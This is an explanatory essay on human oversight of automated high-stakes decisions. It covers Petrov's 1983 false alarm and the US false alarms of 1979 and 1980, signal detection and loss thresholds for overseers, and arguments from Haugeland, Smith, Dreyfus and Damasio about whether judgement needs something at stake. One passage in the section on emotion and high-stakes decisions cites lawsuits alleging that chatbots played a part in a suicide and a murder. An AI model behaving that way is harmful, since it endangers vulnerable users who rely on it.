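# Human oversight of high-stakes automated decisions, and what human judgement adds

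## What human oversight means, and what one officer did in 1983

Human oversight is a person's monitoring of an automated system, with the power to correct or stop it, to prevent harm. Hospitals, courts, welfare agencies, transport operators and armies use it. The systems they oversee include fixed rules written by programmers, risk scores that use data about a person to estimate the chance of an outcome such as reoffending, image classifiers that sort pictures such as scans into categories, and language models that produce text. Laws increasingly require oversight where a wrong decision could deprive someone of their health, liberty or life. People agree much less about what the overseer is there to contribute. Some think humans judge better because they have something to lose. Others care mainly that someone can answer for the result, or that it gets a second check.

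The officer who handled a Soviet false alarm in 1983 explained his decision in several interviews, and his reasons were more technical than they are in the popular story.

### The night of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command at Serpukhov-15, a control centre south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The satellites watched American missile fields for the infrared glow of rocket exhaust. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that the Soviets wanted them because ground radars could detect warheads only once they rose over the horizon, which gave the leadership perhaps 15 minutes' warning, and satellites might extend that to 30. The system had entered service very recently. The month was already tense, as Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September,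 killing all 269 people aboard.

Petrov described what followed in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). A siren went off and a red screen showed the word "launch". A minute later the siren sounded for a second missile, then a third, a fourth and a fifth, and the message changed to "missile strike". The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". His instructions were to go by the computer readouts and report the attack. For a few seconds he could not move. Then he telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. Twenty-three minutes later nothing had exploded, and he knew he had been right.

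Forden and colleagues' best guess is that the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana had lined up, as they could near the equinox, so that high clouds over the base reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep background light out.

Some of his reasons for disbelieving the alert were better than others. The main one, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, was that a real American first strike would come as a barrage meant to cripple the Soviet Union, so five missiles made no sense. He also distrusted the equipment, and had reason to. *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues, 2022) cites a report that he had spent several weeks debugging its main computer. Even the top reliability rating bothered him, because a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks to earn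 it and he doubted that any target could do so under those conditions.

The lack of confirmation from other sensors was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds. The Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015) points out that Soviet radar detected missiles only well after launch, so in the first minutes radar screens would have been empty whether or not the attack was real. Unal and colleagues report that readings from other satellites in the same constellation matched the warning, which counted against a false alarm. Petrov later put the odds at 50-50, and in an interview printed in the Sun Journal in 2004 he said he had been "not even close to 100 percent" sure.

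### How much depended on him

In the popular version, Petrov saved the world. WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov the man who saved the world dies at 77* (2017) quotes the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis, who said that by every protocol Petrov should have passed the alert to his superiors. If he had, Lewis said, any survivors would now be discussing "the great nuclear war of 1983".

Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general and an expert on the country's nuclear forces, disagrees, and told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for radar confirmation whatever Petrov reported. The chain of command partly supports his view. Petrov reported to supervisors at the warning system's headquarters, they reported to the General Staff, and the General Staff would have consulted the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. A confirmed alarm could have led to what Unal and colleagues call a preliminary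 command, which prepares the chain to carry a launch order but doesn't launch anything. They add that the alert may have reached the General Staff automatically, before Petrov had judged it. Petrov kept no log that night, and was reprimanded for it, so nearly everything known about his part comes from his memory.

The sceptics have the stronger argument. Petrov could not start a war, and his report had to go through several people before anyone could launch a missile. But nobody knows, and Petrov did not know, how those people would have responded to a report confirming an attack, with only minutes to decide and after a year of mounting fear.

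### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

The United States also had false alarms in these years, and handled them by procedure. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, describes the process. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor, and radars then tracked the missile as a solid object. Because the two methods rely on different physics, a fault that causes a false detection in one will probably not cause one in the other. Duty officers at four command posts compared their information in a conference call. If the commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, saw a possible threat, a second conference brought in more senior officers. A third would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever convened one. In 1979 the duty officers held 78 calls about possibly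 threatening detections, in addition to 1,544 routine calls.

On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack leaked onto NORAD's live displays. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, stresses that the display had every mark of an all-out strike. Petrov's best reason for doubting his own alarm would not have helped here, because he thought a real war would begin with just this kind of attack. A cross-check exposed the error about six minutes in, when satellite data failed to confirm the attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015).

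A faulty 46-cent chip caused the alarm of 3 June 1980 by putting the digit 2 at random into messages where the number of incoming missiles should have been zero. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. Within minutes the staff at every command post had concluded that the data were false, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers didn't fit the pattern of an attack, and different posts saw different numbers. The same fault caused another false alarm three days later.

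(In one of these episodes Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was a minute away from telephoning the president when word came that other sensors showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, Kimball (2019) to June 1980.)

Hart and Goldwater thought that the system as a whole had worked because the electronics made an error and "the human part correctly evaluated it". Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Russian nuclear forces, was much less impressed when he re-examined the timeline in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). NORAD gave an all-clear three minutes into the alarm of 3 June. Officers in the Pentagon still convened a conference eleven minutes later and escalated it ten minutes after that, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off as a result. The incident lasted 33 minutes. Podvig concludes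 that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, testified to a committee that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" (GAO, 1985).

These verdicts conflict less than they seem to. Nobody took an irrevocable step, but trained people with good sensor data in front of them kept giving weight to a broken display for half an hour. Both sides then changed their arrangements for checking warnings. Under most conditions, American bomber controllers now had to compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor feed before sounding an alert, and the Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite to view the same missile fields from a different angle.

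### Four things a person might add

Petrov's story gets told in support of quite different claims about human judgement, and it helps to pull them apart.

One claim concerns felt stakes, the emotional experience of having something to lose. Petrov certainly felt them. He spoke of legs "of cotton" and of sitting on a hot frying pan, and he told the BBC he knew that nobody could correct a mistake of his. It is unclear whether the dread improved his judgement. A film about him has him speak of not wanting to be responsible for a nuclear war, but when asked about this in 2015, he said there had been no time for such thoughts: "I had to decide how reliable the information sent by the computer was." Dread can also push an officer towards either decision, since fear of incoming warheads is a reason to pick up the telephone and confirm the attack.

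In Petrov's own account, knowledge from outside the system seems far more important. The software had passed its 28 or 29 checks, but none of them covered how a sane government would start a nuclear war or how hastily engineers had put the satellites into service. Unal and colleagues concede that programmers could add a rule about the number of missiles, but they doubt that programmers can foresee every circumstance that would need a rule. The clouds over Montana support that doubt.

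Responsibility for the result is a third candidate. It would have been safer for Petrov to pass the alert up and leave the responsibility to others, and he believed that investigators later tried to make him a scapegoat. But being assigned to a duty is not enough to make a person responsible for the result. *Don't blame me* (2026) states the usual requirements, which are that the person's action causes the outcome and that the person understands the situation well enough. In its experiment, people who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to its crash than people who had such a choice. A person can also be fully responsible for a decision and still get it wrong.

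Finally, a person may serve as an independent second check. The check is valuable because it is independent, and people aren't the only source of independence. Satellites and radars provided much of it in 1979 and 1980. An officer who looks only at the computer's display adds almost none, because any error in the display also misleads the officer. The satellites that agreed with Petrov's first warning may also have been a poor check, if they shared its weakness.

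Evidence for one of the four is not evidence for the others, because one can be present without another. For example, a second radar is independent but feels nothing, and a terrified recruit has a stake in the outcome but no useful knowledge.

### From the system's output to a changed outcome

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when its risks require it. The paper measures the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A nurse who happens to spot a mistake has helped, but a hospital that relies on this has no oversight, because the monitoring isn't deliberate.

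One of their examples is a tool that examines head scans for bleeding. Suppose its output for one scan is a low probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist has to notice that something is off, perhaps a small bright patch, and judge whether the patch is blood and whether the tool's error would endanger the patient. She then intervenes by changing the report. The change also has to take effect. If the emergency doctors read the first version an hour earlier and sent the patient home, her correction may come too late to help.

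Failures accumulate along such a chain, so oversight can let many errors through even when each step usually works. Suppose people notice 90% of a system's errors, judge 90% of those correctly, act on 90% of the ones they judge correctly, and succeed in 90% of those actions. Oversight then stops about two thirds of the errors (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66).

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024) argues that a human overseer is effective only with causal power over the outcome, epistemic access (enough understanding of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. Petrov understood the situation well enough, had self-control once he recovered from the initial shock, and was willing to act against his instructions. Historians still disagree about whether he had causal power over the outcome.

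### In, on and out of the loop

A person is in the loop when nothing happens without their approval, as when a self-checkout will not sell a bottle of wine until an assistant has confirmed the customer's age. A person on the loop watches and can step in, like a driver who lets cruise control hold the speed and keeps a foot near the brake. Out of the loop means that no person takes part in the single decision: a spam filter bins a message that nobody ever sees. (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a position "over the loop", for someone who sets the objectives and reviews the results in aggregate.)

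Real arrangements can be hard to classify. Imbrie and Buchanan's *Hitting the Books* calls Petrov the human in the loop, which is right if the system needed his confirmation before passing on the warning. If the system had already sent the alert to the General Staff automatically, he was on the loop, and his call was an attempt to correct an alert they already had.

It also matters whether the system issues a recommendation or a decision. A satnav recommends a turn, and the driver chooses whether to take it. A bank's fraud software makes a decision when it blocks a card, and the customer finds out when trying to pay. A person overrides a recommendation or a decision by replacing it with something else, as when a driver takes the coast road instead of the satnav's motorway. The distinction matters less where people accept whatever the screen shows, a tendency known as automation bias, because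 a recommendation that nobody ever refuses has the same effect as a decision.

### Misses and false alarms

A smoke alarm can fail to go off when a sofa is smouldering, or it can go off when someone burns toast. The first error is a miss, which means failing to act on a real danger, and the second is a false alarm, which means acting on a danger that isn't there. Making the alarm more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms. Hart and Goldwater called the balance "a continuing problem" for missile warning, where satellites had to detect every launch without overwhelming staff with detections of other heat sources.

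Overseers face the same trade-off, but the danger they look for is an error in the system's output. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses signal detection theory, a standard tool of psychology, to separate two things that an accuracy score combines. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the overseer tells flawed outputs from sound ones. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence of a problem the overseer needs before rejecting an output, and is lower for a more suspicious person. The usual formulas are d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where H is the share of flawed outputs the overseer rejects, F is the share of sound outputs the overseer rejects, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve.

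Suppose one reviewer rejects 84% of flawed outputs and 16% of sound ones, while a colleague rejects 93% and 31%. Both are about equally good at telling flawed outputs from sound ones (d′ is about 2), even though the colleague catches more errors. The colleague is more inclined to reject any output (c is about −0.5 instead of 0), and so also rejects nearly twice as many sound ones. Better information or training might raise d′, but telling reviewers to be more vigilant will probably change only c.

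Distrusting the machine can also be harmful. Hart and Goldwater praised the controllers for dismissing bad data in 1980, but then asked whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first.

Petrov put the odds at 50-50, so the evidence did not settle the matter and the right report depended on which mistake was worse. If he had wrongly dismissed a real attack, the leadership would have lost the minutes before radar picked up the warheads. If he had wrongly confirmed an attack, a General Staff that half expected one would have heard from the responsible officer that it had begun. That comparison favours the call he made, but in these interviews he talked about whether the computer was working and did not describe weighing the two mistakes.

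## The argument that judgement needs something to lose

An old objection to machine decisions is that the machine has nothing to lose by them. Several philosophers have developed this objection into an argument, but they disagree about what the machine lacks. John Haugeland thought it was a self whose life can go well or badly. Brian Cantwell Smith thought it was a commitment to the world. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus thought it was the emotional investment through which people become experts. Some writers on war think it is the feelings that make a soldier reluctant to kill. Fear and dread, which the popular version of the objection emphasises, play a surprisingly small part in most of these arguments.

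### Haugeland: computers don't give a damn

In his 1979 essay "Understanding Natural Language", the American philosopher Haugeland asked what a reader needs in order to understand a text. Computer programs could then barely handle a paragraph of ordinary prose. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland’s understanding*, discusses the essay and applies it to today's language models. Readers need rules, as in chess, where a move makes sense only given the position and the rules. They also need common sense. In "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", the grammar leaves open whether the coat or the tub was wet, but people know it was the coat because they know about raincoats. Finally, readers need to grasp the whole situation, since in a detective novel only the plot determines which words were clues.

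Haugeland then added something about the reader. Stories are full of guilt, pride and folly, and he held that these make sense only to a being "that cares about who it is". As Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* summarises the point, computers have no sense of self, so they have no sense of experience making the self larger or smaller. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. To understand what people say and do, one must grasp how things matter to them.
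2. Only a being to whom its own life matters can grasp that.
3. Nothing matters to a computer, because it has no self for things to matter to.
4. So a computer does not understand what people say and do.

This is an argument about understanding. To reach a conclusion about hospitals or missiles it needs a further premise, that nobody should leave life-and-death decisions to something that doesn't understand them. Epoché Magazine's *Heidegger’s Bots* (2023) supplies it. The essay argues that people have handed grave responsibilities to algorithms that are indifferent even to where their next hour of electricity will come from, and that cannot grasp that lives run out. (It is more hopeful than Haugeland was, and suggests that developers might eventually produce software that cares, by selecting the better models over many generations as breeders select animals.)

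Stuart Dreyfus's remark that AI does not know what death means is related to this argument. The remark is more plausible as a claim that no current language model has had to live with the prospect of its own death than as a claim about information, since any of them can explain death at length. According to Lemelin, though, Haugeland used "death" to mean the collapse of a way of life, as when a scientist's whole discipline stops working. A responsible scientist accepts that this could happen, and gives up the framework if it does.

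In practice, the argument suggests that a decider who cares about getting things right should be quicker to see when the rules no longer fit the case, and readier to set them aside, as Petrov set aside the warning system's reliability rating of "highest".

Language models have removed much of the argument's original support. Lemelin accepts that they appear to meet Haugeland's first three requirements. ChatGPT correctly answers that the raincoat was wet, and researchers who ran the Winograd Schema Challenge, the leading test of such ambiguities, concede that models have beaten it. Lemelin responds that caring changes what all the other abilities are, and so was never a separate module that engineers could add to them. On this view, a person's reading and a model's processing are different in kind even when their answers match. Lemelin therefore rejects the usual comparison with aeroplanes,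 which really fly without flapping their wings.

This saves the argument but weakens it. If the person and the model give the same answers, whatever the model lacks has not made its answers worse. If the lack does affect its answers in some cases, perhaps where the rules no longer fit, researchers can look for it there without first settling what understanding is.

The premise that one must have a stake to understand other people's stakes is also open to doubt. *Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?*, a reply to a later statement of Haugeland's view, objects that he never showed that understanding someone's personal involvement requires simulating it. Even if it does, a system could simulate the involvement without having it. A childless judge can work out what losing custody means to a parent. Haugeland could answer that the judge has lost other things, and it is hard to know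 how much those losses contribute to the judge's understanding.

### Smith: reckoning and judgement

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, built a larger theory around Haugeland's phrase in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. *Reckoning and Judgment*, the summary of a talk he gave on the same theme, uses "reckoning" to mean the calculation that computers excel at. It describes judgement as "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and as suited to the situation in which someone exercises it.

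drossbucket's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022) quotes an example from the book that shows the difference clearly. You tell a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A, but just before it does, a trickster swaps the stick for another. The computer copies the file onto the wrong stick, and Smith objects that it cannot tell that anything has changed. It deals with "whatever is in the slot" and has no notion of the particular stick you meant.

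If two patients swap beds on a hospital ward where the dosing software identifies patients by bed number, the software will send one man's insulin to the other. A nurse who has met them will notice, and even one who hasn't knows that the man in bed 4 may not be the patient listed there. Smith thought that a system capable of judgement must know this and must also care about it. He wrote that the difference between right and wrong "must matter, to it", in a passage the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*.

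As premises and a conclusion:

1. Serious decisions must answer to the world as it is, and not merely to a description of it.
2. To hold a decision to that standard, the decider must know that the description may be wrong and must care whether it is.
3. AI systems as currently conceived process descriptions, and nothing matters to them.
4. So they can reckon but not judge, and people should not rely on them where a task requires judgement.

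Engineers could reply that barcodes on the patients' wrists would let the software catch the swap, perhaps more reliably than a tired nurse. Smith could answer that a barcode is one more description and that wristbands get mixed up too. But the nurse also relies on appearances, such as faces and voices. She differs from the software in that she would mind having been fooled. The USB stick example can't show whether minding makes her catch more errors, because that depends on how nurses actually behave.

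Smith rejected the usual division in which reason is cold and feeling supplies all the commitment, but he was not defending fear or emotion in general. He called judgement dispassionate because it must be fair and open-minded. Mitchell quotes his phrase for this combination of commitment and fairness, a "dispassionate passion". Neither a panicking overseer nor a calculator, therefore, exercises judgement in Smith's sense.

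People also often fall short of judgement as Smith defines it. Mitchell quotes him as calling it the standard "to which human thinking should aspire", so proving that a machine lacks judgement would not show that the clerk who replaces it will exercise any. Smith feared that society would use reckoning for tasks that need judgement, but his theory doesn't offer a clear way to tell which tasks those are. Plenty of human work in courts and benefit offices, including work with serious consequences, consists of applying a table.

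### The Dreyfus model: how caring makes an expert

Hubert Dreyfus, a Berkeley philosopher who taught Haugeland, and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician there, made a claim that is easier to test because it concerns how people learn. *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus, 2004) describes a progression from novice through advanced beginner, competence and proficiency to expertise.

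A novice driver follows rules about things anyone can recognise, such as changing gear when the speedometer shows a certain speed. An advanced beginner also uses cues that take experience to recognise, like the sound of a straining engine. A competent driver can recognise far more details than anyone could attend to, and has to choose a plan that determines which of them matter. Leaving a motorway on a bend, a competent driver weighs speed, surface and traffic, concludes that the car is going too fast, and then chooses between braking and easing off. A proficient driver feels that the car is going too fast but must still decide what to do, while an expert eases off the accelerator without making a decision.

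Learners become emotionally involved at the stage of competence. They have no rule for choosing a plan, so the result feels like their own doing, whereas a novice who fails can blame the rules. Success brings elation, and mistakes "are felt in the pit of the stomach". According to Stuart Dreyfus, these experiences strengthen the ways of seeing a situation that worked and weaken those that didn't, until the right one comes to mind automatically. People who avoid the discomfort by staying with the rules never get past competence.

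The argument would be that expertise in open-ended work is the ability to see what matters without applying rules, and that people learn to do this only by taking their successes and failures to heart. On this view, a machine cannot become an expert because it takes nothing to heart. Dreyfus cites Haugeland's observation that chess programs are good at reaching their goal but do not care about winning.

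In his account, it helps to take responsibility for one's choices and to go over them afterwards, even to brood on them. Enthusiasm and "fear of making a fool of oneself" do not help. He also grants that an expert at work could often be coldly detached, although his summary of the model lists experts as emotionally involved. If the concession stands, having cared in the past matters more in the model than what the expert feels when deciding, so a calm surgeon who remembers thirty years of mistakes fits it better than a terrified one.

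Much of the evidence about high-stakes work comes from Patricia Benner, a nursing researcher who applied the model to hospitals. According to Dreyfus's account of her 1984 book, trainee nurses who stay emotionally involved, and accept both joy in good work and remorse over mistakes, keep developing, while those who hold back stagnate or burn out trying to keep track of all the rules. *From beginner to expert* (1992), by Benner and colleagues, drew on 105 nurses in the intensive care units of eight hospitals. The nurses told stories from their practice in group interviews, and the researchers observed some of them at work and took detailed personal histories. In *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, Rousse and Dreyfus (2021) cite an expert from Benner's work who could tell that a patient's heart was about to stop from his colour, his eyes and whether he trembled, before the monitors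 showed any clear change.

These studies describe expert nursing well but are much weaker on what causes it. Nurses who care about the work probably also stay in it longer, see more patients and seek out harder cases, any of which could produce the expertise without the remorse contributing. Interviews cannot separate these explanations, and stories about a patient whom the nurse saved leave out the hunches that came to nothing. In a critical examination of Benner's theory, Gobet and Chassy offer a rival account based on research on chess memory. They propose that practice stores a great many patterns in memory and that intuition comes from recognising them.

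The Dreyfus argument has also held up worst in chess, an example Stuart Dreyfus uses throughout. In one experiment the brothers had an international master, Julio Kaplan, add up numbers read out at about one a second while he played at five seconds a move, and he more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This is decent evidence that strong players rely little on conscious analysis. But chess programs now beat every human player without caring about winning. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, given only the rules and the final result of each game. The results strengthened the choices that led to wins and weakened the others, which is the role Dreyfus gives to elation and remorse.

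A defender of this argument can fairly say that a hospital ward lacks the clear score that chess has. The disagreement is then about the quality of feedback. A learner without a reliable score may need something like remorse to notice that a case went badly, although a hospital can supply some of the same information by following up its patients.

### Emotion as a restraint on killing

In war, the argument is more about conduct than skill. Law lecturer Joanna Wilson (2025) argues in *AI, war and (in)humanity*, published on an International Committee of the Red Cross blog, that feelings such as empathy and caution restrain violence. She draws on the political scientist Valerie Morkevicius, who holds that a sense of life's fragility makes people treat killing as morally serious, "at least on our better days". Wilson concludes that war should be difficult and that AI should only assist human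 decision-makers.

The reasoning goes as follows:

1. The laws of war leave a great deal to judgement, such as how much harm to civilians is excessive.
2. In that space, what stops people from killing too readily is partly that killing is hard to bear.
3. A machine finds nothing hard to bear.
4. So if machines make these decisions, a restraint on killing disappears.

Wilson acknowledges that soldiers' emotions are not all of this kind, and mentions revenge killings and calculated cruelty. She answers that armies should protect whatever humanity remains on the battlefield, and that opaque AI systems are arguably no more predictable than people. She does not compare how often emotion has restrained soldiers with how often it has driven them to kill. This makes Morkevicius's reservation about "better days" important, because the argument depends on how common such days are.

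A soldier who dreads killing an innocent person will want more evidence before shooting. In signal detection terms, dread changes the criterion for shooting, so the soldier spares more civilians but also lets more real attackers go. That may well be the right trade-off, but it does not make the soldier any better at telling the two apart, and an army could get a similar effect by programming a machine to hold fire unless it is nearly certain. Wilson also believes that emotion helps people perceive nuance, which would make them better at telling civilians from attackers, but she supports this with other writers' assertions and no measurements.

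### Damasio's patients and the somatic marker hypothesis

The idea that people reason badly without emotion has scientific as well as philosophical support, most famously from Antonio Damasio, a neurologist then at the University of Iowa. In *Descartes' Error* (1994) he described a patient he called Elliot, who had a brain tumour removed along with part of his frontal lobes. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests and could list sensible options for solving a problem, but he lost his job, put his savings into a bad venture and divorced twice. He talked about all of it with very little feeling.

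Damasio thought the flatness explained the bad decisions. According to his somatic marker hypothesis, an experience that turns out badly produces a bodily state, such as a racing heart or a tight stomach. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, links that state to the kind of situation that caused it. When a similar choice comes up, the region reactivates the state, and the unpleasant feeling marks the option as one to avoid before the person has reasoned it through. Sometimes the body itself reacts, and sometimes the brain only imitates the signals the body would have sent, a shortcut Damasio called the "as-if" loop. Without the markers, a person has to compare every option at length.

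The book describes how such damage both helped and hindered one patient. He drove safely over ice because, unlike other drivers, he did not panic and brake. The next day he spent most of half an hour weighing reasons for and against two possible dates for an appointment.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues designed a card game to study this kind of failure in the laboratory. Each player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and draws cards one at a time from any of four decks. The game ends after 100 cards, but players don't know this in advance. Every card wins the player some money, and some cards also carry a loss.

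| Deck | Gain per card | Losses over ten cards | Net result over ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five losses, $1,250 in all | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one loss of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five losses, $250 in all | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one loss of $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B look better at first because they pay twice as much. Someone who drew all 100 cards from them would lose about $2,500, more than the loan, while someone who kept to C and D would win about $2,500.

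In the first study, in 1994, healthy players sampled every deck and then gradually came to prefer C and D. Patients with ventromedial damage kept going back to A and B. Later the team measured skin conductance, which rises with slight sweating and is a rough sign of emotional arousal. Both groups reacted after they won or lost money. But healthy players also began to react before drawing, and more strongly before drawing from a bad deck. The patients never developed this anticipatory response.

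The most famous result came from "Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy" (1997), which tested ten healthy players and six patients. The experimenters stopped the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask players what they thought was going on. Healthy players showed anticipatory responses and began to favour the good decks before they could say that any deck was risky. Seven of the ten eventually explained how the game worked, and the three who never could still chose well. Three of the patients also worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them. Players' bodies seemed to register the risk before they were aware of it, and knowing about the risk seemed to be useless without that bodily signal.

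Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged the first half of this in 2004. They suspected that the broad questions had missed much of what players knew. They had healthy people play the game and asked them to rate each deck from −10 to +10, estimate what it paid on average, and name the one they would choose if they had to stick with a single deck. Players reported the better strategy more reliably than they followed it, and when they chose well, they nearly always had enough conscious knowledge to explain the choice. Hidden bodily signals might still exist, but the results gave no reason to assume them.

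The skin responses are ambiguous too. Tomb and colleagues (2002) rearranged the payoffs so that the good decks carried the larger wins and losses. People still chose the good decks, but their stronger anticipatory responses now came before choices from those decks. The responses may therefore reflect how much money a card could win or lose, rather than whether the deck is bad.

Barnaby Dunn, Tim Dalgleish and Andrew Lawrence reviewed the literature in 2006. They found that players could work the game out consciously, that the skin data could be interpreted in several ways, and that few studies had tested whether signals from the body cause good choices. The direct evidence fitted the theory poorly, because people with pure autonomic failure, which largely abolishes these bodily reactions, played no worse than healthy people. Damasio can explain this with the as-if loop, in which the brain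 works without the body's signals, but then it is hard to say what result would count against the hypothesis. The reviewers called the theory elegant but said it needed more evidence to remain tenable.

Damasio's group replied to Maia and McClelland that the hypothesis had never required the knowledge to be unconscious, and pointed again to the patients who knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway. The 2004 study tested only healthy people, so it doesn't undermine that finding. But the patients may have had trouble changing their minds after a good start. In the original game, the big losses come after a run of easy wins, so a player has to unlearn an early preference for decks A and B. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards in 2005 so that the losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage played about as well as healthy people.

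So the bodily part of the theory is poorly supported. The clinical observation behind it has much better support. Damage to this region can severely impair a person's practical decisions while leaving intelligence largely intact, and the same people often show blunted emotion. The region does something that matters a great deal to human choice. This function probably has to do with attaching value to outcomes, but nobody has shown that it is a feeling.

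### Three different claims

Writers on automated decisions often go from discussing Elliot to drawing conclusions about machines in a couple of sentences. The argument usually depends on three claims that each need separate support.

The modest claim is that emotion helps human brains decide. Damasio's work with patients supports it, with the reservations above, and Benner's work with nurses is consistent with it. It is a good reason not to train overseers to feel nothing, though it can be true even if particular emotions make decisions worse at particular moments. The claim is about brains that evolved to use emotion, so we can't infer from it what a differently built system needs.

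The far stronger claim that any good decider needs emotion is false, because a simple program can do well on the Iowa task. A few lines of code that keep a running average for each deck will find that A and B lose about $25 a card while C and D gain as much, and will then stay with C and D. The code has no body and nothing to lose, and the same is true of chess programs, which decide at a much higher level of skill.

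Defenders of the argument might naturally narrow it to decisions with a moral side. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?*, DeVita imagines an emergency department overwhelmed by a motorway pile-up. The doctors must keep combining medical facts with moral considerations as the situation changes, and DeVita holds that the mixture is too complex to compute, because moral knowledge comes from living among other people. DeVita argues mainly against Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua Skorburg, who propose training a system for allocating donor kidneys on surveys of what people consider relevant, such as age and time on the waiting list, and then correcting the data for bias. DeVita cites lawsuits over chatbots' alleged part in a suicide and a murder as evidence that such systems lack the necessary emotion. Even if the allegations are accurate, these terrible failures don't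 show that missing emotion was the cause, and people with ordinary feelings have also encouraged suicides. Supporting the claim would require comparing decisions by emotional and unemotional deciders on the same cases, which DeVita doesn't do.

(Some defenders, Smith perhaps among them, would say that nothing counts as judgement unless something is at stake for the one who judges. They may use the word that way. The claim is then true by definition, and it no longer predicts that a machine will make more mistakes.)

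The last claim is that a decider without emotion should not be allowed to decide, however well it does. This is a moral claim, so no card game can confirm or refute it. Wilson partly relies on it when she writes that respect for humanity requires someone to accept responsibility for a decision to kill. People do sometimes withhold authority from a decider for reasons other than accuracy. A judge may not hear a case about a company in which she owns shares, even if everyone is sure she would decide it correctly. But she is disqualified because she does have something to lose. Anyone who wants a decider with a stake therefore has to say whether they mean a stake in reaching the right answer, which courts hope every judge has, or a stake in which side wins, which disqualifies a judge.

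## Does anxiety make decisions better?

Even if emotion helps people decide, a machine may not need it. Anxiety is useful in dangerous situations because it slows people down, makes them check again, and leads them to give a rare disaster more weight than its small probability would suggest. Software can do all of this without feeling anything. A bank's computer can hold a large transfer for a day, and a program that reads scans can pass the blurry ones to a radiologist instead of guessing. The program's designers can also assign each kind of error a number, called a cost weight, so that it treats a missed tumour as far worse than a needless biopsy.

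This counterargument might fail if anxious people made better decisions in some way that cost weights can't reproduce. To assess it, we need to know both how the weights work and how people behave when they have something to lose.

### How much evidence an action needs

Take a doctor who must decide whether to order a biopsy, and let p be the probability that the patient has cancer. Ordering the biopsy is a mistake only if the patient is healthy, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × L_false, where L_false is the loss from a false alarm. Doing nothing is a mistake only if the patient has cancer, so its expected loss is p × L_miss, where L_miss is the loss from a miss. The biopsy is the better choice when

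p × L_miss > (1 − p) × L_false,

which rearranges to

p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss).

Each loss is how much worse that mistake is than the right decision for the same patient. If a missed cancer is 50 times as bad as a needless biopsy, a biopsy is justified when the probability of cancer is above 1/51, or about 2%.

The rule can recommend acting on evidence that sounds weak. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues used a standard puzzle in *Cognitive Biases*, in which 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of the women who have cancer and for 9.6% of those who don't. Most people greatly overestimate the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer, which is only about 7.8% because most positive results come from the much larger group of women without cancer. That is still well above the rule's 2% threshold, so under the rule she should have the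 biopsy. After a negative result the chance is about 0.2%, so she shouldn't.

For 10,000 such women, the total losses come out as follows, counting a needless biopsy as 1 and a missed cancer as 50.

| Policy | Needless biopsies | Missed cancers | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy nobody | 0 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Biopsy after a positive mammogram | 950 | 20 | 1,950 |
| Biopsy everyone | 9,900 | 0 | 9,900 |

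The same arithmetic can also favour checking. Suppose a further scan would settle the question for certain, with a tenth of the loss of a needless biopsy. Doing the biopsy now has an expected loss of 1 − p, doing nothing has an expected loss of 50p, and the scan has a loss of 0.1 whatever it shows. The scan is then the best choice whenever p is between 0.2% and 90%. A system that follows this rule will check almost every doubtful case, but it will also stop checking once the evidence is strong enough, which anxious people can find hard.

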